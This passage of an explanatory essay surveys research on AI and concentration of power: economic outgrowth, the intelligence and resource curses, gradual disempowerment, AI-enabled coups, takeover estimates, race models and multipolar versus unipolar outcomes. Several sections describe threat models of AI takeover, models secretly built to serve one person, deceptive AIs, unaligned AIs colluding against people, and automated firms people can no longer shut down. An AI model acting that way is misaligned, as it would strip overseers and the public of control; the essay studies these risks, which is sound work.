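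A leader would also have to turn its intelligence into power before the others caught up. Millidge thinks that winning elections or buying out competitors would take too long, and that the fastest method would be to break into rivals' computers and sabotage their training. The success of such an attack would depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. He expects defence to keep the advantage in general but suspects that a far superior AI would be a formidable attacker.

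His last reason is that the others can join forces against the leader. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who expands early can usually beat computer-controlled opponents, but human opponents notice and form an alliance. Suppose a leader has 40% of the world's power and three rivals have 20% each. The leader can beat any one of them but not all three together. If growth depends on the size of a trading group, the three also grow faster together than the leader does alone.

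But the alliance has to hold, and the leader needs to win over only one of the three rivals to have 60%. In a close contest, each rival could demand a lot in return for changing sides. Today's alliances don't clearly fit Millidge's argument either, because the United States has the largest economy and most of the leading AI suppliers, and much of the rest of the rich world is allied with it. An alliance could therefore keep power spread between countries, or it could help one group of countries pull ahead of the others.

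### Trade, theft and force

#### Copying and trade

Davidson is most worried by the objection that followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Britain tried to prevent such copying during the industrial revolution by banning skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to America having memorized the design of the mill's machines, and within a few years he had a working mill in Rhode Island. By the end of the nineteenth century the United States and Germany both produced more steel than Britain.

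AI advances may be hard to keep from rivals. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its first reasoning model much easier to reproduce by publishing a single chart, when it announced the model, of how performance rose with computing power. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train their own on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

Trade would spread the technology even if nobody stole it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be worth the most when it worked with them. For example, it could show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots could build the next generation there. If several American suppliers competed for the contract, the German factory owners would keep most of the gain. American companies could buy the factories, but the German government could still tax or regulate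 them.

#### Theft

Spies have helped countries close large technological gaps before. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others had passed on the design.

AI might make this kind of theft harder. A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the discussion forum LessWrong argues that leaks would nearly stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. Even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it. To go from 1% of world output to 90% in five years, a country would have to almost quadruple its output every year relative to everyone else's. The AI's human owners would also still need access to it, and anyone who deceived or bribed them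 might get access too.

#### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Davidson sees such controls as the most likely start of an attempt by one group of countries to outgrow another. Controls are better at limiting how much AI a rival can run than at stopping it from learning how AI works. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules and which the United States banned from sale to China in 2023. Controls can also provoke retaliation, as when China cut off gallium exports, and they give the target country a strong reason to develop its own chips. If that country succeeded, the leader would lose its advantage as well as the sales.

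#### Military response

Davidson deliberately leaves military action out of his analysis, but a country that expected a rival to outgrow it would have a reason to act early. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as Thucydides' trap, in which a leading power feels pressure to go to war while it is still stronger than the power overtaking it. A country that is falling behind could feel the same pressure. Fourteen years would give it plenty of time to prepare, and it could attack its rival's data centres without invading. Data centres are large, use a lot of electricity and can't move, and the factories in Taiwan that make most advanced processors are just as exposed.

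Fear of the consequences has often restrained governments. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Israel, however, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Nuclear weapons would also limit what a leader could do with its wealth. Even a country with 90% of world output would struggle to give orders to a nuclear-armed rival unless it could stop that rival's missiles. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that getting close to that ability is dangerous, because a rival that expects to lose its deterrent may strike before it does.

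## Governments that no longer need workers, officials or soldiers

A government's need for its people helps protect them from it. They pay its taxes, work in its offices and serve in its army, and they can refuse to do some of this. Full automation could end that need. Nuclear weapons may protect a weak country from a strong one, but they don't protect people from their own government.

### Why rulers serve the people they need

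David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion." *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) applies this to AI. Its author, Dean Ball, whose team at OpenAI studies how free societies could adapt to the technology, points out that governments have always needed soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy to use force, all funded by taxes that people had to be willing to pay. Autonomous weapons and taxes on data centres could replace both the staff and the taxpayers.

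The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers gave their subjects rights largely in exchange for money and soldiers for their wars. In 1297, for example, Edward I of England needed taxes to fight in Flanders, and his opponents made him reaffirm Magna Carta and promise not to levy such taxes again without consent.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues turned this kind of bargaining into a general theory, called selectorate theory, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). A leader's winning coalition is the group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a dictatorship it may be a few hundred generals and party bosses, while in a democracy it is a large fraction of the voters. The selectorate is the wider group from which a leader could draw supporters.

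Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend and can either share it among the coalition or build a water system worth $500 to each resident. Members of a coalition of 1,000 would get $1 million each and prefer the cash, while members of a coalition of 10 million would get $100 each and prefer the water. The two options are equally good for a coalition of 2 million. Leaders with large coalitions therefore spend more on things that everyone can use.

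A leader can pay each supporter less when the selectorate is large relative to the coalition. A general who helps a challenger to power may not get a place in the new coalition. If the challenger could choose any 1,000 people from a selectorate of 10 million, the general's chance would be one in 10,000. He would therefore stay loyal for much less than $1 million, and the leader could keep the rest.

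The evidence for the theory is disputed because coalition size is hard to measure separately from democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that most of the book's statistical results disappear with proper controls for democracy. Bueno de Mesquita's team replied with new tests that they thought supported the theory.

Soldiers, officials and taxpayers have some influence over a leader even where they have no vote, because the government can't run without them. If machines replaced them, the coalition a leader depends on could shrink to the few people who control the machines. Selectorate theory predicts that those people would prefer cash to public goods.

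A 2010 argument by Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith is even more relevant to automation. A free press and good communications make workers more productive, but they also help people organise a revolt. A ruler who relies on taxes from work loses revenue by suppressing the press and communications. A ruler with income from oil or foreign aid loses little, and is more likely to respond to unrest with a crackdown.

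### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the intelligence curse. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they argue that once AI can do all the work, states and companies will no longer need ordinary people and will stop investing in them. They expect companies to freeze junior hiring first and then replace people at increasingly senior levels.

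The name comes from the resource curse, the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with worse governments. Political scientists call a state that lives on such income a rentier state. Michael Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* gives a definition by the economist Hazem Beblawi, in which the money comes from foreigners, goes directly to the state, and takes only a few people to generate.

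Like an oilfield, a fully automated economy would need few people to generate income. But customers would pay the AI companies, so the money would go directly to the state only if the government owned the AI. A government that taxed the companies heavily instead would depend on a few firms, and their owners might become the group whose support it needed to stay in power.

#### Whether the resource curse exists

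Ross, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the best-known case for the resource curse in 2001. Using data on 113 countries, he found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a larger security force. It may also leave people without the education and specialised jobs that help them organise. Smith and Waldner report in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that his article has almost 4,000 citations.

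Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that such comparisons between countries are misleading. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and differences in their histories might explain their politics. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data going back as far as 1800 and compared each country with itself as its resource income changed. They found no systematic tendency for resource income to fuel authoritarianism.

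*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. The difference was fivefold when only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person were counted as oil producers. The curse also appeared when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time, as Haber and Menaldo had done.

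Their explanation is that governments did not get most of the oil money until the 1970s. Before then, seven large Western companies controlled the trade and kept most of the profit. Governments then nationalised their oilfields or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and prices soared. The early data are also thin, since only four countries produced at least $100 of oil per person in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

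Haber and Menaldo also pointed out that most of 53 resource-reliant countries eventually became more democratic. Andersen and Ross replied that countries without oil had made much more progress over the same period. Data from oil countries alone can't show whether oil slowed their move toward democracy.

The later evidence seems more relevant to me because it comes from the period when oil money reached governments. It suggests that the political effects of AI will depend on who collects the profits. Private companies collect them now, as they did with oil before the 1970s. But oil-producing governments changed that within about a decade, and a government that needed money could do the same to AI companies in its territory.

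#### Norway and the order of events

Norway is the standard counterexample. It had been a democracy for generations when oil companies found its first large oilfield in 1969, and it has remained one. The government saves its oil income in a fund now worth about $2 trillion and spends only a few per cent of the fund a year. *Natural Resources* (2011), a survey of the economic research, also counts Botswana among the successes.

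Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, explains such cases with a formal model in which the order of events matters. Laws and institutions that already limit leaders when the resource money arrives can survive it, but leaders who are unconstrained at that point have little reason to accept limits afterwards. By this reasoning, established democracies have a better chance than dictatorships of surviving full automation with their institutions intact.

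Norway is a weaker precedent than it looks because its government still needs Norwegians. Ordinary taxes fund most of its budget, and its army still conscripts young people. Gulf monarchies such as Qatar rely on their citizens much less. They give citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs but little say in government, so a state that doesn't need its people may still keep them comfortable.

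### Losing control without a coup

Drago and Laine worry about powerful people with no reason to care about everyone else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control even if nobody tried to seize it and AI never improved in sudden jumps. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large systems such as the economy, culture and the state now produce roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
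2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.
3. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, people who lose their wages also have less money to spend, so companies pay less attention to what they want.
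4. Some incentives already harm people, and AI would pursue them more effectively. A company that profits from addictive videos could make far more addictive ones.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads. Companies that grow rich from AI can buy political influence, as in Zingales's vicious circle, and can also shape public opinion.
6. Eventually people might be unable to command resources or influence decisions, and perhaps even to feed themselves if AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

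Competition is the main reason they expect this to happen against most people's wishes. A firm that checks every AI decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and it may go out of business. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and obey labour laws when they hire people, but few equivalent rules apply to AI.

They also think fixing one problem can worsen another. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a basic income. Nobody would go hungry, but citizens would rely on the government for their income when it no longer needed their taxes. If the government then cancelled an election, citizens would have little to bargain with.

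#### Objections

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several such scenarios, finds that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. This is questionable because millions of people who had lost their jobs might strike, riot or elect a government that banned the technology. But revolts don't always work. When English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent about 12,000 troops against them and the machines stayed, though the troops could in principle have refused their orders.

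Another objection is that people could use AI to protect themselves. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, a voter could ask one which policies would reduce her influence in ten years, and trade unions or parliaments could do the same. Kulveit and colleagues answer that obedient AI is not enough, because users who follow sensible advice might still lose out to competitors who give up more control. A shopkeeper may know that automation weakens workers in general and still automate because the shop across the road has. Governments have solved some collective problems of this kind. For example, laws ended child labour in most rich countries even though it was profitable.

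In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the debate about superintelligence to 1990s science fiction and doubt that AI will lead to a bureaucracy without people. If they are right and AI always needs human staff, governments would still depend on people, as Kulveit and colleagues want. AI has taken over enough skilled work since 2025 that Farrell and Shalizi's view has become harder to defend, though no government yet runs without officials.

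### Carvalho's worst case

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is more concerned with the people who would control AI. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes what he calls a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome, and three ways it could develop.

Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies could then buy up energy, logistics and other industries, and become so important to national security that they merged with the state. They could punish a country by cutting off its AI, much as workers withhold their labour in a general strike. Carvalho notes that this scenario depends on the leading companies staying well ahead of their competitors, which Goldstein and Salib think unlikely.

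The political danger exists whether or not one company leads in AI. Carvalho argues that the rich have always needed workers, and that industrial countries built welfare states partly because elites feared socialist revolution. If robots did the work and guarded the property, elites would no longer need workers or fear revolution, so they would lose both reasons to pay for schools or a basic income. At the extreme, they might see no reason for other people to exist.

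That extreme requires owners to care about nothing except what others can do for them, which isn't how people generally behave. Rich countries give foreign aid to people who have no power over them, though it came to only about 0.3% of their national income in 2024. If the owners of an economy a hundred times as large as today's gave away the same fraction, it would equal about a third of current world output. Other people could live well on that for as long as the giving continued.

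Carvalho also expects AI to make people less capable. If young people see that machines will do a job better, fewer will train for it, and those who do will have fewer people to learn from. He thinks human productivity could fall so far that total output shrinks. That would require people's output to fall faster than machines' output rose, and Restrepo's model suggests the opposite.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

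Seizing or keeping power by force requires thousands of people to carry out orders, and some may refuse. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin, but civil servants would not work for the new government, the central bank would not give it money, and workers went on strike. The coup collapsed within days. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev ended soon afterwards.

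Refusal can matter even when it is rare. If a plot needs 50 units and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 obey is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. In reality, soldiers watch one another, so one refusal can encourage others, and plotters who expect this may never try.

When some soldiers refuse orders, a ruler can sometimes find others who will obey. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government replaced him, and other units opened fire. In 2011 Bahrain's monarchy put down an uprising with a police force that included many foreign recruits, and Saudi Arabia sent about 1,000 soldiers to support it.

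AI could supply forces that never refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. They worry most about armies, where autonomous weapons could obey one person. Armed forces would probably be cautious about adopting such weapons at first, but might rush if they feared a rival was ahead. A head of state could also press for military AI that puts the leader's orders first, despite laws to the contrary.

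They also consider AI systems secretly built to serve one person while appearing to serve the public, and situations in which a small group has much better AI than everyone else. In both cases, the people who would normally object might not realise in time that anything was wrong.

Using copies of one AI model would also remove the units' independence, which made refusal so likely in the example. If the same model controlled all 50 units and had a 5% chance of refusing, there would be a 95% chance that all of them obeyed. But if developers successfully trained the model to reject illegal orders, all 50 units would refuse them. So it matters a great deal who decides what military AI will refuse to do.

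Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate other companies, while American forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations in Iran. An AI supplier can refuse a government, as a soldier can, but the government can replace the supplier more easily if several others sell similar AI.

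### Myerson on office jobs and local politics

Power could also concentrate long before AI can do everything. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) divides workers by what they did during the covid-19 pandemic. Networkers could work from home, because their jobs consist of receiving information, applying what they know and sending out more information. Caretakers had to go out and look after something in a particular place. In May 2020, about a third of employed Americans were working from home because of the pandemic.

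In the nineteenth century, motors replaced muscles, while the telegraph and other electrical inventions made human brains more useful. Large organisations then hired millions of educated people to process information. Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, suggests that the growth of this middle class may have helped democracy to spread. He thinks these workers are now at greater risk of being replaced, because AI can learn from records of how experts respond to digital information. If AI reverses the growth in their numbers, fewer people will run larger corporations and government departments.

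Myerson wants countries to respond partly by strengthening local political institutions, which fits his earlier work. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (Myerson 2024), he argues that a state needs agents who serve the nation ahead of their local connections, but also people with local roots who trust it enough to invest. In *Outlook for democracy and democratic institutions* (Myerson 2021), he calls elected local governments the essential elements of civil society. A mayor who runs a city well can build a reputation and a group of supporters, then challenge a national leader who governs badly.

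Local institutions would be especially useful in the world Myerson expects, because caretakers would still live and work in the places those institutions serve. Local governments also control things that AI companies need, such as building permits. But they often depend on national governments for money, and in many countries national law can override them. If robots eventually replaced caretakers too, towns would lose the leverage they still had from people working there, though not their votes or their land.

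### Torges's estimate of a takeover

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), Stefan Torges estimates a 23% chance that a deliberate takeover will leave fewer than 25 people in control of humanity's future, with nobody able to remove them. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It leaves out the kind of gradual change that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because no one seizes power in that process.

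Most of the risk in his estimate involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. He gives the routes for company leaders a total of only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and could stop it.

These figures rest largely on Torges's judgement, as he acknowledges. He estimated a range for each route, using his intuition and a simple model whose inputs were also his guesses, and then added the midpoints. The ranges can be wide, such as 2–10% for an autocracy overtaking the democracies.

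He also assumes a 70% chance that a country can turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Almost all of the routes depend on this, so halving it to 35% would cut the total to about 12%. Many people doubt that both of his starting assumptions will hold. If they see a 50% chance that both hold, his 23% becomes less than 12% overall.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI look like measurements but are guesses, because no validated model produces them. Their objection also applies to Torges's total. His comparison between routes is probably more useful, because his reason for ranking governments above companies doesn't require an exact probability.

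### Why existing institutions might hold

People who can't work can still vote. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support retired people, take more than a third of the American federal budget. Pensioners can't go on strike, but politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. This is probably the best evidence that citizens could keep some power under full automation. The evidence is limited because most pensioners have working relatives, and younger voters expect to retire one day. Voting also gives citizens power only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers obey the winner.

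Courts and parliaments can also stop leaders who overreach. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got in and voted to end martial law, many of the soldiers held back from using force, and Yoon lifted the order after about six hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. If machines had taken the soldiers' place, the outcome would have depended on who controlled them.

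#### Governments and companies

Governments have many ways to restrain companies. China stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares in November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, and its founder, Jack Ma, later gave up control. Segal describes the Chinese Communist Party as firmly in command of the country's technology firms.

He thinks the United States has no such settled balance, because AI companies understand the technology better than regulators do and have far more money to spend on it. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Small countries are in a weaker position because a company could cut them off from its models in a dispute over tax.

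A government strong enough to control AI companies could also use their technology against its own citizens, so this protection works only if something else restrains the government. This is why a partnership between a head of government and an AI company ranks high on Torges's list.

#### People who would lose power

Legislators, judges, generals, regional governors and rich families would all lose from a takeover by 25 people, and many of them can resist one. Even a dictator's allies have reason to worry. Suppose a leader shares $1 billion among 1,000 supporters and plans to drop half of them at random. Each supporter would have an even chance of getting $2 million or nothing, instead of a certain $1 million. They would take a large risk for no average gain.

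But they have to recognise the danger and act together, and powerful people sometimes give their power away. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The Communist deputies had been arrested, and there were stormtroopers in the building.

In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) suggests that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes how a state could use AI to watch everyone for signs of dissent.

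The effects of automation may depend heavily on how healthy a country's institutions are when it arrives, as Wiens's model suggests for oil. Krugman's *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026) argues that the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, with its steeply progressive taxes and strong antitrust enforcement, would probably have contained much of the damage. Billionaires now have far more wealth and influence, so he expects greater harm unless AI itself provokes a reaction against them. Voters would have the most leverage if that reaction came while the government still depended on their taxes.

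## Whether one dominant actor or several would be safer

If citizens lose control of their own government, rival governments or companies might still restrain it, which is one reason to prefer several centres of power to one. But rivals can also race, go to war and spread dangerous technology, so some people who worry about AI would feel safer with a single dominant actor.

### The dangers of one dominant actor

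Tyranny is the most familiar danger of having one dominant actor. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. The killing ended when Vietnam invaded. Vietnam was mainly responding to Cambodian raids across the border, but it removed a government that Cambodians couldn't remove themselves. If one actor dominated the world, no outside power could remove it.

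80,000 Hours also thinks that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers would be tempted to break their promises once nobody could punish them. It considers the more hopeful possibilities that someone might take power reluctantly to stop a reckless race, and that a ruler with nobody to fear would have less reason to silence critics. It finds these plausible but not very convincing, since spite and fanaticism would remain.

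A dominant actor could also make mistakes that nobody else can correct. In 1948 the Soviet Union suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's support. Geneticists in other countries kept working, so Soviet biologists could learn from their research when the policy ended in the 1960s. If a world government had imposed the same policy, genetics might have disappeared for much longer.

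Moral mistakes might last longer under one dominant actor. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the Romans or the Victorians had made their moral blind spots permanent. A dictator's values usually lose their force after the dictator dies, but AI systems could go on enforcing them. When power is spread out, more people can question the prevailing values and live by different ones.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, adds that a single dominant actor would be a single point of failure. An organisation that controlled all advanced AI would attract hackers and extortionists, and an accident there could affect everyone. It would also test its systems less thoroughly than a whole industry would, so a deceptive AI might fool it more easily. The essay claims that unipolar government has historically gone together with totalitarianism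 and genocide. This is weak evidence, because no government has ever dominated the world. The worst regimes of the twentieth century all had powerful rivals, and some used those rivals as an excuse for repression.

### The dangers that one dominant actor might avoid

80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power could reduce other risks. A sole AI developer would have no competitor pushing it to neglect safety, a world with one power would have no great-power wars, and fewer people would have access to dangerous technology.

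Suppose each holder of some technology has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe with it, by accident or on purpose. With 100 independent holders, the chance of a catastrophe that year is 9.5%. But governments can limit the number of holders without one of them ruling the rest. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, partly because most other countries promised by treaty not to build them.

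The argument about war compares the one-time risk that a single dominant actor treats humanity badly with the smaller, yearly risk of catastrophic war among several powers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a dominant actor would treat humanity well. Several powers would be safer over a century only if the risk of a catastrophic war stayed below about 0.22% a year. At 1% a year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of avoiding such a war for the whole century. If the chance of a good dominant actor were 50%, several powers would be safer as long as the risk of war stayed below about 0.7% a year. Nobody knows any of these probabilities, which is a large part of why the disagreement persists.

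The comparison also leaves out how either outcome would come about. Rivals that expected one project to take over might strike first, as the Foresight essay also warns, so even someone who would prefer a world with one power might not want anyone to try to create it.

### Models of safety races

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the pressure to neglect safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI is safe, and an unsafe AI is a disaster for everyone. Enmity measures how much teams hate losing. At 0 they don't mind who builds a safe AI, and at 1 they find losing as bad as a disaster.

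Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in skill, both teams know this, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a care level of 0.5, the follower will choose just under 0.3 and win, because a 30% chance of a safe victory is better than a defeat worth nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its care level to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

If enmity is only 0.25, the leader can choose a care level of 0.8. Losing is then worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 to the follower. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to lower its own care to 0.6, which would make winning worth 0.6 as well, so it gains nothing by trying. The chance of disaster falls to 20%.

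More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer. If skill levels are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the second-best is 1/3 with two teams and 1/10 with nine. A team with no rivals would choose the highest level of care.

This supports the case for a single developer, but the model assumes that the winner takes everything. Teams would have less reason to gamble if they expected to survive coming second, so part of the danger comes from the prospect of a unipolar outcome. The model also assumes that carelessness never costs the winner customers. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) cites work showing that some industries have raced towards higher standards. In aviation, competition has both encouraged carelessness and punished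 it. Boeing hurried its 737 MAX into production to compete with Airbus, two of the planes crashed and killed 346 people, and Boeing then lost billions of dollars and many orders. An AI company could learn from a similar failure only if enough people survived to stop buying its products.

### *The Polarity Problem*

In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several superintelligent AIs would probably be safer for humanity than one. The paper is about AIs that pursue power for their own goals, without human owners in charge. Goldstein also co-wrote the argument that AI is not a natural monopoly.

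One paper considers a case in which each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values fit humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many AIs survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. The paper compares humanity's position with that of small countries, which can influence events by joining coalitions.

Whether having several AIs is safer than relying on one depends on how many aligned AIs humanity needs as allies. The table shows the chances with ten AIs, assuming each one's alignment is independent of the others'.

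| Aligned AIs needed to protect humanity | Chance that ten AIs include that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.015% |

If each AI independently has a 10% chance of siding with humanity, ten AIs are safer than one when two allies are enough for humanity to survive, but not when it needs three. With thousands of AIs, the share of allies would almost certainly be close to 10%, so humanity would almost certainly survive if it needed 5% of them on its side, and almost certainly lose if it needed 20%.

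The argument can also reverse if alignment usually works. Suppose each AI independently has a 90% chance of being aligned, but a single hostile one could release an unstoppable disease. The chance that no AI is hostile would then be 90% with one AI but only 35% with ten. So the case for several AIs is strongest when alignment is unreliable and defence is easier than destruction.

The AIs' chances might not be independent either. If every developer used the same training method and it had a hidden flaw, all ten AIs could turn out hostile together. A reader commenting on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes a more modest case for variety. Even if people were too weak to defeat either of two rival AIs, they might be able to decide which one won. AIs with unrelated designs would also be less likely to work together to deceive people, so people could learn more by having them check each other's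 claims.

#### Attack, defence and delay

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model which outcome is likely to arise. Suppose one AI becomes able to act on its own, and a rival reaches the same stage 51 days later. Preparing an attack that would permanently disable the rival takes 100 days, and preparing a complete defence takes 50. The rival's defence is ready on day 101, one day too late, so a single AI survives. In general, this happens if:

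attack time < delay + defence time

The formula favours the leader, because the rival has to make up its delay as well as prepare its defence. If scarce computing power made preparing the attack and the defence each take 50% longer, the attack would be ready on day 150 and the defence on day 126, so both AIs would survive.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks may well be quicker than defences, at least in cyberwarfare with small budgets, because an attacker and a defender who each find one flaw in the defender's software will rarely find the same one. The outcome Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer is therefore unlikely in their simplest model, and they look for ways to change this.

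Rivals can deter an AI from attacking by making failure worse for it. Suppose an AI values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It will attack if it thinks it has more than a 20% chance of winning. If the others could punish a failed attack so severely that it was worth 0, the AI would need a chance above 60%. Having more rivals also discourages attack, because an attacker has to defeat them all. With an 80% chance against each of five independent rivals, its chance of total victory is 33%. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a further reason to spend its time on defence.

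#### Where the argument is weak

The model assumes that the AIs can't avoid a fight by making a deal, because the leader would still gain from attacking after its rival had made concessions. But if deals don't hold, humanity can't rely on a coalition, because people would be its weakest members and their allies could abandon them after getting what they wanted. If deals hold, the unaligned AIs could make one that leaves people out. The paper gives no reason to expect that AIs would make deals with humanity but not against it.

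The aligned AIs might also do worse than the others. Alignment could take extra time and money, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that aligned AIs could be slightly less capable. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, reports that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished this disadvantage from the disadvantage of having good values. An AI that refuses to lie or kill has fewer strategies than one that doesn't. If these disadvantages are large, a population that starts out 10% aligned could end up with a much smaller aligned share.

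Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for a multipolar outcome tentative. They acknowledge that persistent war between AIs could kill human bystanders, which might make it safer to gamble on one dominant actor. They also point out that encouraging more AI projects would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such AIs.

### Competition that drives incomes down

Several powers could harm people without fighting. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, summarises his prediction that in a world with cheap substitutes for workers, little regulation and secure property, human wages would fall to about the price of the substitute, possibly below what a person needs to live. Afflictor, a blog, quotes his comparison with American horses, whose numbers fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s.

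The mechanism resembles Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until most people can barely feed themselves. If an AI worker costs $1 an hour to run and can earn $10, competing owners will keep making copies until the wage falls close to $1. Human populations take decades to grow this way, but owners can copy software in minutes.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which ems, software copies of particular people's brains, do most of the work. He expects ems to compete until they earn little more than the cost of their hardware, and to spend most of their waking hours working. He doesn't think this would make their lives worthless, since most people in history have also lived near subsistence. Ordinary humans couldn't compete for work, but they could live well on investments if they had any.

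Restrepo's more hopeful result for total pay holds only if land and energy aren't scarce. Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports that the economist Anton Korinek fears a case where they are scarce and superintelligent machines take more and more of them until most people fall below subsistence.

A single dominant actor could stop the decline in wages by limiting the number of copies. Rivals would find this harder, because any owner who held back would lose business to the others. How bad the decline would be also depends on whether the workers can suffer. If AI workers feel nothing, a wage of $1 an hour just makes goods cheap, which would benefit people with shares or a basic income. But competition might cause enormous suffering if the workers are more like ems, which presumably could suffer.

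### Critch's account of failure without a culprit

Critch describes how competition could lead to human extinction without anyone intending it. In his main story, software that advises managers becomes so good that the managers let it run their companies. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and eventually they need nothing from anyone else. Their products are so cheap that regulators can't show the companies harm consumers. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

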